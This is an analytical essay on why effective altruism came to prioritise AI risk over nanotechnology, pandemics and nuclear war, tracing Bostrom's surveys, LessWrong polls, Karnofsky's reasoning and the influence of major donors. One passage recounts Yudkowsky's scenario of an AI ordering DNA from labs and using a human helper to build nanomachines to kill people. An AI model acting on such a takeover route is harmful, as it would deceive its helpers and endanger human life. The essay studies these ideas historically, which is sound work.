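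Facts alone can't fully explain the focus on AI, because people's backgrounds affect which claims they take seriously enough to investigate. Someone who had spent years on the Extropians list would have found superintelligence easy to imagine in 2005, when most economists or doctors would have quickly dismissed it. The shared assumptions that Brennan describes could therefore explain why EA considered AI at all, when other philanthropists didn't.

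They don't explain why EA took up this part of the transhumanist programme and left most of the rest. LessWrong's members in 2011 were at least as interested in cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, as in AI. Of the 1,090 people in the survey, 47 had signed up for cryonics and another 583 were considering it. Many also hoped for drugs that would stop ageing. Neither became a main cause in EA. In 2021, a member whom Gleiberman quotes listed the recognised causes as AI safety, pandemic preparedness, animal welfare and global poverty, and two of those four have no obvious connection to transhumanism. EA's criteria for choosing causes are a plausible explanation, since freezing a few thousand volunteers does little for anyone else.

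### What Bostrom's circle feared in 2008

EA could have inherited a ranking with AI at the top only if the people it learned from had one, and in 2002 Bostrom did not. *Existential Risk Mitigation* (Swift 2009) reproduces the list of risks from his paper, taken from a LessWrong post. The list starts with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, followed by nuclear war, and badly programmed superintelligence comes later.

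The nanotechnology he meant is hypothetical. It would consist of machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves, as the engineer Eric Drexler had imagined in the 1980s. A country or group with such machines might make new weapons cheaply and in enormous quantities. The machines might also escape by accident and turn everything around them into more machines, a scenario known as "grey goo".

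In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, and Yudkowsky was among the speakers. The organisers gave out an informal survey, and *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median estimates for disasters before 2100.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
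| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Participants rated AI and nanotechnology weapons as equally likely to cause extinction, above every other risk, but rated AI less likely than those weapons to cause smaller disasters. Their median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19 percent. Sandberg and Bostrom warn readers to treat all the figures with caution, and they don't say how many people answered. Some who left a question blank may have meant zero, which would make the medians too high.

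AI already stood out in the survey because participants' median estimate of the chance that it would kill a billion people was no higher than their median estimate of the chance that it would kill everyone, as though they could hardly imagine a very large AI disaster that left survivors. For engineered pandemics, they put extinction at only a fifth as likely as a billion deaths. A group concerned with catastrophes in general would therefore have had good reason to work on pandemics, while one concerned only with extinction would have been drawn towards AI and nanotechnology. EA's existential risk wing adopted Bostrom's definition of the problem, which favoured AI even before anyone ranked it first.

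The institute's public message in those years was broad. Global catastrophic risks were one of its four research programmes, and the book of essays it launched at the conference had a foreword by the astronomer Martin Rees. In an interview for EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, Bostrom named nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, pandemics, despotism and economic collapse as leading dangers for the near to medium term. Asked for advice to policymakers, several participants in the conference survey suggested nuclear disarmament. They disagreed about technologies such as AI and nanotechnology. Some wanted governments to avoid funding them, while others wanted crash programmes to get them into the right hands first.

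### What LessWrong feared

Even Yudkowsky's readers on LessWrong were divided over which existential risk they feared most. In the 2011 survey, 194 people named an engineered pandemic, 180 named unfriendly AI, and 151 named nuclear war. Nanotechnology and asteroids had 46 votes each.

A gap of 14 votes means little, but the gap was larger in the next year's survey, when 23 percent chose engineered pandemics and 13.5 percent chose AI. AI also came slightly behind environmental collapse. The question asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90 percent of humanity before 2100. Someone could choose pandemics and still think AI was more likely to kill everyone, or expect AI to become dangerous only after 2100. Even so, no more than about one in six members of the online community most closely associated with AI risk put AI first in either year.

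One reader thought the 2011 result reflected badly on the Singularity Institute, given how many members had read Yudkowsky's essays. Another replied that critics would have called it groupthink if more than 80 percent had named AI.

A commenter on the 2011 survey results found that more committed members were more likely to call unfriendly AI the greatest existential risk. The commenter combined three measures of commitment (time in the community, how much of Yudkowsky's work a person had read, and points earned for posting) and compared them with the answers of 822 people. Committed members may have learned this view from Yudkowsky, or people who already agreed with him may have read more and stayed longer.

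This pattern leaves part of the lineage explanation intact. If EA drew its AI specialists from LessWrong's most committed members, the average reader's fear of pandemics wouldn't have mattered much. But the pattern also means that EA's founders could find plenty of rationalists who disagreed with prioritizing AI. *Other Existential Risks*, a 2010 LessWrong post, set out to examine the Singularity Institute's claims that working on AI was the best way for it to prevent catastrophe and that donating to it was the cheapest way to reduce existential risk. People who knew the institute's arguments well still treated these claims as open questions.

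### How AI displaced nanotechnology

Nanotechnology ranked first on Bostrom's list in 2002 and joint first in 2008, but Ord didn't give it a separate figure in his 2020 table of existential risks. The same circle of people dropped nanotechnology as a priority and kept AI, so the fact that concern about AI came from that circle can't explain why it remained a priority.

One reason is that the feared technology didn't arrive. Governments spent heavily on nanotechnology in the 2000s, but most of the money went to new materials, coatings and electronics. Nobody built a machine that could assemble arbitrary objects from atoms, and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's version was impossible. AI had disappointed people for decades too, but from 2012 it began to improve quickly, just as EA was taking shape.

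Another argument concerned the order of AI and nanotechnology. A superintelligent machine could design advanced nanotechnology, but nanotechnology wouldn't tell anyone how to make a superintelligent machine safe. In his chapter for the 2008 book, Yudkowsky described an AI system that emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, has a human helper mix the proteins they send back, and so makes its first tiny machines. In this story, nanotechnology is one of the tools AI uses to kill people. Anyone who found it convincing would have counted much of the danger from nanotechnology as danger from AI, without becoming less worried about nanotechnology itself.

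LessWrong's members also debated which technology left less room for error. A grey goo accident would need a fault in the specific part of the machines that controls copying, but some members thought that almost any mistake in designing a superintelligent system's goals could be fatal. Their view assumed that such a system would be both very powerful and hard to correct, which sceptics doubted.

AI also had a full-time advocate. The Singularity Institute published, held events and raised money from a few technology entrepreneurs, and Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of essays for an audience that enjoyed arguing with him. Drexler's followers had their own organisations, but none created anything like LessWrong. Nanotechnology might have stayed on EA's list longer if the arguments for worrying about it had been as good as those for AI and a better writer had made them.

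The slow progress of nanotechnology is still the most important of these reasons. It was public evidence that the danger was further away than people had thought, and a group that merely repeated its elders' beliefs would have ignored it.

### The Cambridge comparison

The Cambridge case is close to a natural experiment. Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk there in 2012, the year the Centre for Effective Altruism was formally established. The two centres had much in common. Tallinn also funded the Singularity Institute and later many EA projects, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Cambridge centre in its early years, came from the Future of Humanity Institute.

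The Cambridge centre worked on AI, engineered pandemics, climate change and the loss of biodiversity, and never treated the last three as minor interests. Luke Kemp was working there when he led the *Climate Endgame* paper on extreme warming. Cambridge arrived at a different mix of priorities despite similar intellectual origins and some of the same funding.

The comparison is imperfect. Rees had been warning about bioterrorism and environmental damage for years, so the centre had a second intellectual influence that EA lacked. Some of its leaders also helped to start a separate Cambridge institute devoted to AI in 2016, and counting the two together would make Cambridge look less evenly balanced.

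The two organisations also had different jobs. A university centre can study four dangers for decades without deciding which is worst, and it has some reason not to, since it needs researchers from several departments. EA tells people where to donate next and which career to choose, so it has to rank problems. Anyone who follows a ranking will put most of their effort into whatever comes first, even if the lead is small. EA's founders inherited a short list of dangers from Bostrom and his friends, but the habit of choosing a top priority came from the part of the movement that compared charities.

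## What happened between 2012 and 2017?

Holden Karnofsky came from the part of the movement that compared charities, and he knew the case for focusing on AI risk long before he accepted it. In 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, he met Carl Shulman and others who told him about Yudkowsky's ideas and Bostrom's argument for reducing existential risk. In 2012 he publicly advised donors against funding the Singularity Institute, but in 2016 he made AI a major priority at Open Philanthropy. He wrote down his views at most stages, so we can check his explanation for the change against what he had said earlier.

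### The case against the Singularity Institute

In June 2010, Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that he didn't think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors, but that he intended to learn more and planned to attend its Singularity Summit that year. Nick Beckstead replied that he had been meaning to ask Karnofsky a lot of questions about existential risks.

People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute. On 11 May 2012, Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* on LessWrong to explain why GiveWell would not recommend it. Some of his objections were technical. The institute wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent machine goals that matched human values. Karnofsky thought that switching on such a machine would have a more than 90 percent chance of ending in disaster, even if a hundred of the world's most able people had checked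 the proof that it was safe. He argued that the proof might contain a mistake or define safety wrongly, that the machine might have a faulty picture of the world, and that nobody could test the theory first.

He also thought that the institute had ignored a safer design, which he called "tool" AI. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. An "agent" would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Nearly all existing software either worked as a tool or easily could, so he expected advanced AI to work that way too. He argued that the institute might be increasing the danger by encouraging people to build agents.

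A systems administrator replied to the post that he routinely wrote programs to answer a question and, once they did so reliably, let them act without him to save himself work. Another reader pointed out that people might follow a tool's complicated plan without understanding what it would do.

Karnofsky's other objections were to the institute itself, which had achieved little and seemed badly run. Many of its supporters told him that, given the stakes, even a tiny chance of success made it worth funding. He rejected this argument and noted that the institute's leading figures did too. Luke Muehlhauser, its director, accepted the criticism of its past competence. He said Karnofsky's other complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet clearly answered in writing.

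Even in this post, Karnofsky called reducing existential risk "a fairly promising area for philanthropy" and said he would investigate it further. His later change of mind was therefore not a complete reversal.

### How Open Philanthropy ranked the risks

In January 2014, the team that became Open Philanthropy began a brief investigation of AI risk while looking for causes to fund. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, published that June, Berger (2014) ranked the candidates in the order he would have chosen them that day. Biosecurity came first, research on geoengineering (cooling the planet artificially if climate change proved worse than expected) second, and AI third.

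Berger had ruled out most natural dangers partly because humanity has survived them for several hundred thousand years. If there were a 10 percent chance of extinction every 10,000 years, the chance of surviving thirty such periods would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. The true risk from nature is therefore probably lower than 10 percent per 10,000 years, while new technologies have no comparable record.

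Berger set aside nuclear weapons and most work on climate change because other donors were already funding them. He estimated that philanthropists gave tens of millions of dollars a year to nuclear security and hundreds of millions to climate change, but less than $10 million to any other catastrophic risk. He ranked biosecurity first even though the US government was spending about $5 billion a year on it, because he thought that governments and foundations had different incentives and that a donor might influence how the government spent its money. The same argument could have been made for nuclear weapons, so their low ranking depended partly on a judgement about whether to count government spending as well as philanthropy.

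Berger was lukewarm about AI. Most AI researchers didn't see powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk, and he was inclined to defer to them, though he hadn't seen a rigorous public assessment that supported their view. He guessed that AI would receive less money than the other two causes. Karnofsky added a note saying that he found AI considerably more promising. He wasn't sure whether so few people were working on the problem because of "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or because of neglect. He guessed it was neglect and, if so, hoped to make AI a priority.

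AI moved up over the next two years. The table follows it alongside the main alternatives.

| Date | AI | Biosecurity | Geoengineering | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Third, with staff divided | First | Second | Set aside as crowded |
| October 2014 | Brief investigation | Deeper investigation | Deeper investigation | Not a leading candidate |
| Early 2015 | In the second group | First | In the second group | Not in the top two groups |
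| March 2016 | Focus area | Focus area | Not a focus area | Not a focus area |
| May 2016 | Larger bet than any other focus area | Focus area | Not a focus area | Not a focus area |

The October entries come from Karnofsky's *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* (2014). A few months later, Open Philanthropy (2015) made hiring a biosecurity specialist its highest priority in this area. It called biosecurity the most threatening risk on its list, "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". It put AI in the second group, along with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Open Philanthropy was cautious about AI partly because Elon Musk had just committed $10 million to AI safety research, and it didn't know how much would be left for another donor to fund.

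Open Philanthropy spent part of 2015 answering that question. It helped pay for the research programme that Musk was funding, then hired Daniel Dewey on contract to survey the whole field. By 2 March 2016, its page on global catastrophic risks listed two focus areas, biosecurity and AI.

On 6 May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a larger commitment that year than any other focus area. The commitment was mainly of senior staff's time, which was scarcer than money. Dewey, the programme's officer, wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) that AI was still taking up a lot of senior staff's time. Open Philanthropy also made a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017.

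### Karnofsky's explanation

*Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 6 September 2016) summarises why Karnofsky changed his mind, and a longer personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, gives his full account. The most important question for him had been why so few people with relevant expertise shared the Singularity Institute's concerns. In 2012 he had assumed that people with this expertise existed and had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. His best guess at those counterarguments was the distinction between tools and agents.

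He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's questions or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have definite reasons for dismissing the danger.

Karnofsky describes the reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as the most dramatic piece of new evidence. He had skimmed the book before it came out and thought its message was very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it attracted a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. He saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools and agents, and friends in the field told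 him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues.

The argument had hardly changed, but Karnofsky had seen that the experts who did not accept it offered no strong counterargument in response to a famous book. This could count as evidence that they didn't have one, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose he had thought it equally likely that experts did or didn't have a strong counterargument, and that if they had one, there was an 80% chance the book would prompt them to state it publicly. When no such argument appeared, the odds that there wasn't one would rise from even to 5 to 1.

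In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Open Philanthropy had paused its investigation to wait for the conference, and sent two people. Afterwards, many researchers signed an open letter calling for work to make AI reliable and beneficial, and Musk made his $10 million commitment. The letter was worded too broadly for Karnofsky to regard it as a clear endorsement of *Superintelligence*, but together with reports from the conference, it convinced him that the experts weren't holding back a decisive objection.

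He concluded that no academic field could be considered "the locus of relevant expertise" on the dangers of advanced AI. The questions were partly technical and partly social, and they had little to do with what computer scientists were working on at the time. As far as he knew, nobody had thought harder about them than Bostrom and the staff of the Singularity Institute, by then called MIRI.

This conclusion makes most AI researchers' lack of concern weak evidence against the danger. Russell's support was still informative, whether or not he was an expert on AI risk, because a leading AI researcher would be well placed to know if a simple technical objection made the worry foolish.

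Karnofsky also learned more about the technology, including reinforcement learning, in which a system uses trial and error to maximize a reward that its designers specify. This made him think that an agent might be much easier to build than a tool, and that people might struggle to see how advanced systems reached their decisions. Both points directly undermined his 2012 objection.

Views on timing also changed. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defines "transformative AI" as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. By May 2016 he thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within twenty years, though he was much more confident that the chance was at least 1 percent. Without the possibility of its arriving that soon, he would still have funded work on AI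 but would have given it lower priority. The shorter timescale also weakened his long-standing worry that early technical research would be useless by the time anyone built such a system.

His impression in 2016 was that a globally catastrophic accident was unlikely overall, since he expected people to take precautions, but that the probability might still be high enough to matter a great deal. He also saw a risk that publicity about the dangers would mislead journalists and lead to premature regulation.

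### Friends and colleagues

Karnofsky expected readers to wonder whether his social circle had influenced him. He thought it had, but called it a relatively minor factor. By 2016 he shared a house with Beckstead, who had moved from the Future of Humanity Institute to Open Philanthropy and introduced him to some of the community's views. His other housemates sympathised with effective altruism but weren't closely involved in it, and he said he had little social contact with other members.

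He may have underestimated this influence, since several of his other reasons also depended on people he knew. His picture of what AI researchers believed came partly from friends in the field. Shulman's reasoning particularly impressed him. He also learned in conversation that key staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute didn't rely on tiny probabilities and generally expected to show that the scenarios they feared were at least 1 or 10 percent likely.

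Karnofsky's opinions of AI risk and of effective altruism also reinforced each other. As he came to take the danger seriously, he gave the community credit for noticing it early, and his growing trust in the community made him more willing to believe that its arguments about AI were careful. He acknowledges that his changes of mind helped to drive one another, so treating them as separate reasons would count some of the same evidence twice.

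This partly supports the lineage explanation. People close to Bostrom and Yudkowsky introduced Karnofsky to the idea, Bostrom wrote the book that helped change his mind, and a former member of Bostrom's institute became his colleague. But Karnofsky had known some of these people and their arguments for years without being persuaded. He changed his mind when outsiders responded differently than he had predicted.

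### The rest of the movement

AI became more prominent elsewhere in effective altruism at about the same time. At the EA Global conference in the summer of 2015, held at Google's headquarters in California, Musk appeared with Bostrom and Russell on a panel about AI. Dylan Matthews, who attended for Vox, left worried that a movement once mostly about global poverty was becoming increasingly about AI research. The next year, 80,000 Hours put AI at the top of its scored list of problems.

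Two of the movement's main organisations therefore chose AI in 2016, but they didn't do so independently, because they shared a framework that researchers at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had helped to develop. When Open Philanthropy looked for people who compared catastrophic risks, Berger found that most of them had ties to effective altruism. It published conversations with two of these people, one of whom was Shulman, then a research associate at the institute.

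Karnofsky was impressed that his team's criteria had led it to causes that effective altruists already favoured, including AI, biosecurity and farm animal welfare. This agreement would have been stronger evidence if the team had consulted a separate set of advisers.

### Measurement and intuition

*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) compares how effective altruists justified spending on three causes. It combines three earlier projects, each based on documents and interviews, with 40 new interviews. For AI safety, it draws on 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism, plus 15 of the new ones.

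Effective altruists working on neglected tropical diseases tried to calculate how much good each extra dollar did. The money usually paid for more of an existing treatment. The calculations could be wrong. In 2012, Giving What We Can revised its estimate for deworming pills after the British charity Cochrane found serious errors in the figures behind it.

The second case is cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells without killing animals. Animal Charity Evaluators, an EA organisation that reviews animal charities, supported work on it but considered its own rough cost-effectiveness estimate too speculative. Advocates suggested that cultured meat could compete with ordinary meat in about a decade, but the organisation thought 10 to 70 years was more realistic.

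Taillandier and colleagues found that people relied mainly on intuition about how much was at stake when it came to AI safety. They quote Karnofsky's 2016 case as an example and argue that the criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability leave much room for personal judgement.

Nobody measured the benefits of AI safety. Karnofsky gave a rough probability for transformative AI, but he argued for its importance in words and did not estimate how much good a dollar would do. Still, he did not rely on intuition alone. He had stated in advance what he thought experts believed, spent more than two years checking, and changed his mind when his predictions failed.

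Their comparison also can't explain why effective altruists prioritized AI over pandemics, because it includes no other existential risk. Open Philanthropy had no measurements of lives saved per dollar for preventing an engineered pandemic either. A willingness to act on judgement helps explain how effective altruists could move beyond funding mosquito nets, but it would also have allowed them to put biosecurity first, as Berger did in 2014.

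One of their interviewees, a graduate student in computer science, at first rejected the arguments for AI safety because they conflicted with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind about working on it after thinking about population ethics, the branch of philosophy about how much it matters whether future people exist. For him, at least, concern for future generations came before he chose AI. That concern plays a much smaller part in Karnofsky's account.

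Taillandier and colleagues also report tension between the movement's leaders and other members. A researcher at Open Philanthropy told them that the leadership had become more interested in existential risks and might seem out of touch with the rest of the community. A few interviews can't show how common this feeling was, but the surveys support the idea that leaders shifted first, since AI caught up with global health in members' ratings only after 2020.

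### How much depended on a few people?

Open Philanthropy deliberately gave a lot of weight to the views of individual leaders. Karnofsky wrote that his own change of mind was a major factor in its decision to work on AI risk. The disagreement in June 2014 gives some idea of what might have happened without him. If Berger's view had prevailed, AI would probably have received less money, at least until he too changed his mind. (He now runs the organisation, which has since greatly increased its spending on AI.)

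Even if Karnofsky had decided differently, AI would have had supporters. Musk and Tallinn were already funding research, and 80,000 Hours might have ranked AI first anyway. But few other people could have brought it a fortune as large as Moskovitz and Tuna's, so Karnofsky's decision probably led effective altruism to focus on AI earlier and more heavily.

Endorsement by well-known scientists mattered to Karnofsky, mainly as evidence that there was no hidden counterargument. After the conference and Musk's donation, Open Philanthropy kept biosecurity first, treated Musk's money as a possible reason to stay out, and checked whether the field still needed funding, as people applying the movement's criteria would. If Karnofsky had simply been following prestige, AI should have moved to the top of the list right away. It moved up after the check, and after he had come to think that transformative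 AI might arrive sooner.

The weakest part of his reasoning is that he had to judge the critics himself. In 2011 he told the Singularity Institute that his intuitions didn't matter much, because he knew so little about AI research. By 2015 his conclusion depended on finding AI researchers' criticisms unconvincing. He had learned more about the subject by then, but he had also come to trust the people on one side of the argument.

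Karnofsky's full account says that, after this experience, he would now give more weight to ideas that attracted serious attention among effective altruists, and less to the fact that recognised experts hadn't endorsed them. Open Philanthropy also decided to fund the growth of the effective altruism community, and put Beckstead in charge of that work.

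## Did the money lead the choice or follow it?

Karnofsky's change of mind mattered because Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had a fortune to give away. Work on AI risk has always depended on a few wealthy donors, nearly all of whom made their money in technology. One explanation for the movement's focus on AI is that these donors chose it and everyone else followed. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* comes close to this view when it describes "a few billionaire donors" charting the movement's path.

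In a weaker version, other people came up with the ideas and donors' money determined which ideas grew. This requires only that ideas with rich supporters did better than equally good ideas without them. The strong version requires either that donors favoured AI before the people they funded did, or that those people changed their minds when the grants arrived.

### The Singularity Institute's donors

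Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, was the Singularity Institute's main donor in its early years. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* says his support began sometime between 2004 and 2009. By then, Yudkowsky had already founded the institute and written *Creating Friendly AI*, about how to build a superintelligence that would treat people well. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, puts the Thiel Foundation's total at $1,627,000 and lists it as a past donor. Thiel also gave the institute access to other rich people. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* describes a party at his San Francisco house, with perhaps a hundred guests from the technology world, that launched the institute's second Singularity Summit.

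Thiel wanted AI to arrive sooner. In a talk at the Oxford Union, transcribed in New Savanna's *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), he recalled that people around 2003 thought superhuman AI was somewhat dangerous but were mostly hopeful about it. He remembered the institute pushing for faster progress. By 2015 he felt that it had lost this drive and gone from transhumanism to something "Luddite". Thiel may exaggerate the change, since Yudkowsky was writing about the dangers long before 2015. But if he is even roughly right, the institute came to oppose what its main early donor wanted.

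Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers who built Skype, already feared AI when he began to give. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he came across one of Yudkowsky's essays in 2007, wrote a program to download the rest, and spent most of a year reading more than a thousand articles and posts. He then emailed Yudkowsky, talked to him for four hours in a Californian café, and gave the institute $5,000. His own gifts had reached $1.6 million by 2026.

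Fortune (2020) gives a different account, in which investing in the AI company DeepMind first made Tallinn worry. His own words from 2011 are better evidence. He says in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention.

That conversation is also evidence of how far a rich man's advocacy could go. Tallinn told Karnofsky that he put the chance of an AI disaster killing everyone at 10 percent or more, and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Karnofsky replied that none of them knew anything about bombs, and that the institute's work was like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use. Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic ten years later, was also on the call. He thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they would probably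 not apply to what actually happened.

Tallinn offered to spend a day going through the evidence, and he and Karnofsky kept arguing by email for at least another week. A year later Karnofsky published his case against funding the institute.

Tallinn had no more success in steering the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, despite giving it almost $200,000 at the start. The centre went on studying subjects other than AI, such as climate change and nuclear war, which he told Popular Science were "really just gateway drugs". He hoped these subjects would draw people in and that fear of superintelligence would make them stay.

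Thiel and Tallinn were both funding work on AI before effective altruism had a name, which is the best evidence for the strong version of the claim that money led the choice. But they funded an institute that already existed, whose founder had his own ideas, and neither of them changed Karnofsky's mind about AI.

### Musk's ten million dollars

On 15 January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial, about three times what AI Impacts estimates the whole field spent that year. Musk was already an adviser to the Cambridge centre, according to CSER (2015). The previous summer he had recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

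Musk gave the money within days of the Puerto Rico conference and its open letter, after the researchers had signed. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him pointing to "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" and adding that he agreed with them. He also had his own reasons for giving.

The institute invited applications from around the world and chose 37 projects. One, on keeping AI weapons under human control, was worth $136,000, according to Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. The largest award created a joint research centre for Bostrom's institute and the Cambridge centre, and was worth £1 million, according to University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Open Philanthropy contributed about $1.2 million to the programme.

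The publicity may have mattered as much as the grants. *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) listed coverage in eight publications within a week. Computer scientists who had never heard of the Singularity Institute could now see that someone famous would fund AI safety research.

### Moskovitz and Tuna

Moskovitz and Tuna had enough money to redirect the whole movement. They came to it through GiveWell and global poverty, and they let Karnofsky's team look for causes. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 but stated reservations about its research. Open Philanthropy's account of that grant mainly reflects the judgements of Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey, none of whom was a donor. Open Philanthropy has since given MIRI $15.9 million, almost ten times as much as Thiel's foundation.

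The other organisations that favoured AI mostly did so before this money reached them. Even 80,000 Hours, which came to AI later than MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, ranked it top a year before receiving its first large grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017. But its staff knew that the movement's richest donor was moving towards AI, so the hope of a grant could still have influenced the ranking.

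The couple could also refuse to fund areas the staff chose. In 2024 their foundation stopped funding several small areas that Open Philanthropy's staff had supported, including wild animal welfare and the possible moral status of digital minds. The staff chose AI with the couple's consent. If the couple had thought AI risk was nonsense in 2016, Karnofsky would have needed another donor.

### The FTX Future Fund

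Sam Bankman-Fried got his plan for doing good from effective altruism. MacAskill met him in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and suggested he take a well-paid job and give the money away. In February 2022, Bankman-Fried, by then the owner of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The plan was to spend between $100 million and $1 billion that year. According to EA Forum's *Future Fund*, Beckstead and MacAskill were among the five people who ran it.

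By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Its staff chose some projects themselves and found others through an open call, which drew more than 1,700 applications. The rest of the money went through "regrantors", people outside the fund who each had a budget to give away. There were eventually more than a hundred of them. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* explains that large funders don't always know about the best opportunities.

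| Who chose the grants | AI | Pandemics and recovery from catastrophe | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund's staff, on their own initiative | $5 million | $18 million | $73 million |
| The fund's staff, from open applications | $5 million | $12 million | $27 million |
| Regrantors | $11 million | $1 million | $31 million |
| Total, with rounding | $20 million | $30 million | $132 million |

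AI received only 15 percent of the money, less than pandemics did. The fund's staff gave three times as much to pandemics as to AI, whereas the regrantors gave eleven times as much to AI as to pandemics. AI did best where the donor's employees had the least say, which is the opposite of what the strong version of the money-led view predicts.

The regrantors weren't a random sample of the movement, because the fund selected them and screened their choices. Their budgets also suited small projects. Their 60 AI grants averaged less than $200,000, but the staff's three grants for pandemics averaged $6 million. People who worked on AI safety probably knew plenty of others who needed a year's salary, while a project to prevent pandemics may need laboratories or equipment.

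Bankman-Fried's companies put far more into AI as an investment. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a New York Times count of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI organisations, of which $500 million went to Anthropic. That $500 million bought shares, which FTX's bankruptcy administrators later sold for about $1.3 billion to repay its customers. His political spending favoured pandemic preparedness. A committee he founded spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former Future of Humanity Institute researcher who ran for Congress in Oregon on that issue and lost.

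FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, and the fund's team resigned the same day. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that the team did not expect to be able to honour its commitments, and that at least 20 researchers at leading universities had grants of more than $100,000. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* describes recipients who had lost their funding or feared having to pay it back. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year after the bankruptcy.

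Members' ratings of AI kept rising after FTX collapsed and much of the money vanished, which suggests that funding wasn't driving their interest. This evidence is limited, because Open Philanthropy was still funding AI, and ChatGPT came out in the same month as the collapse and could have raised interest by itself. The collapse also removed a large donor that had given more to pandemics than to AI, which left the movement more dependent on funders who favoured AI.

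### Money from Anthropic

People who feared AI have since become rich by building it. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match. His account is first-hand, but it describes promises and doesn't establish how much money will reach charities, when, or for which causes. The shares could also lose value before anyone sells them.

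Some of the older donors also have a stake in this growth. Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* describes Tallinn as an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

Wealth from Anthropic came too late to have caused the choice of AI in 2016. Amodei was concerned about AI before he made his fortune. By 2016 he had got over his doubts of 2011. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda, and later led OpenAI's safety team before leaving to start Anthropic. The new money may still entrench the movement's focus, since people who spent their careers on AI safety seem more likely than most to fund it.

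### Pandemics and nuclear war

Having a rich donor explains little about why a cause grows, as biosecurity shows. Open Philanthropy at first ranked biosecurity above AI, and the Future Fund later gave it more money than AI. Biosecurity still didn't keep pace with AI, partly because Open Philanthropy came to prefer AI, but also because AI had more people asking for grants, as the regrantors' choices suggest.

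Nuclear risk, by contrast, had researchers with decades of experience and the backing of universities and think tanks, but they relied on foundations with no ties to effective altruism. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest of these, announced that it would leave the field, and it wound down its grants over the next few years. This left less money to pay nuclear experts, even though their arguments were no worse than before.

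Effective altruists filled only part of the gap. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, used some of its Future Fund money for nuclear weapons policy. The Future Fund's own category for great-power relations had received $2 million by June 2022. Open Philanthropy had paid for research on nuclear winter but never made nuclear weapons a focus area.

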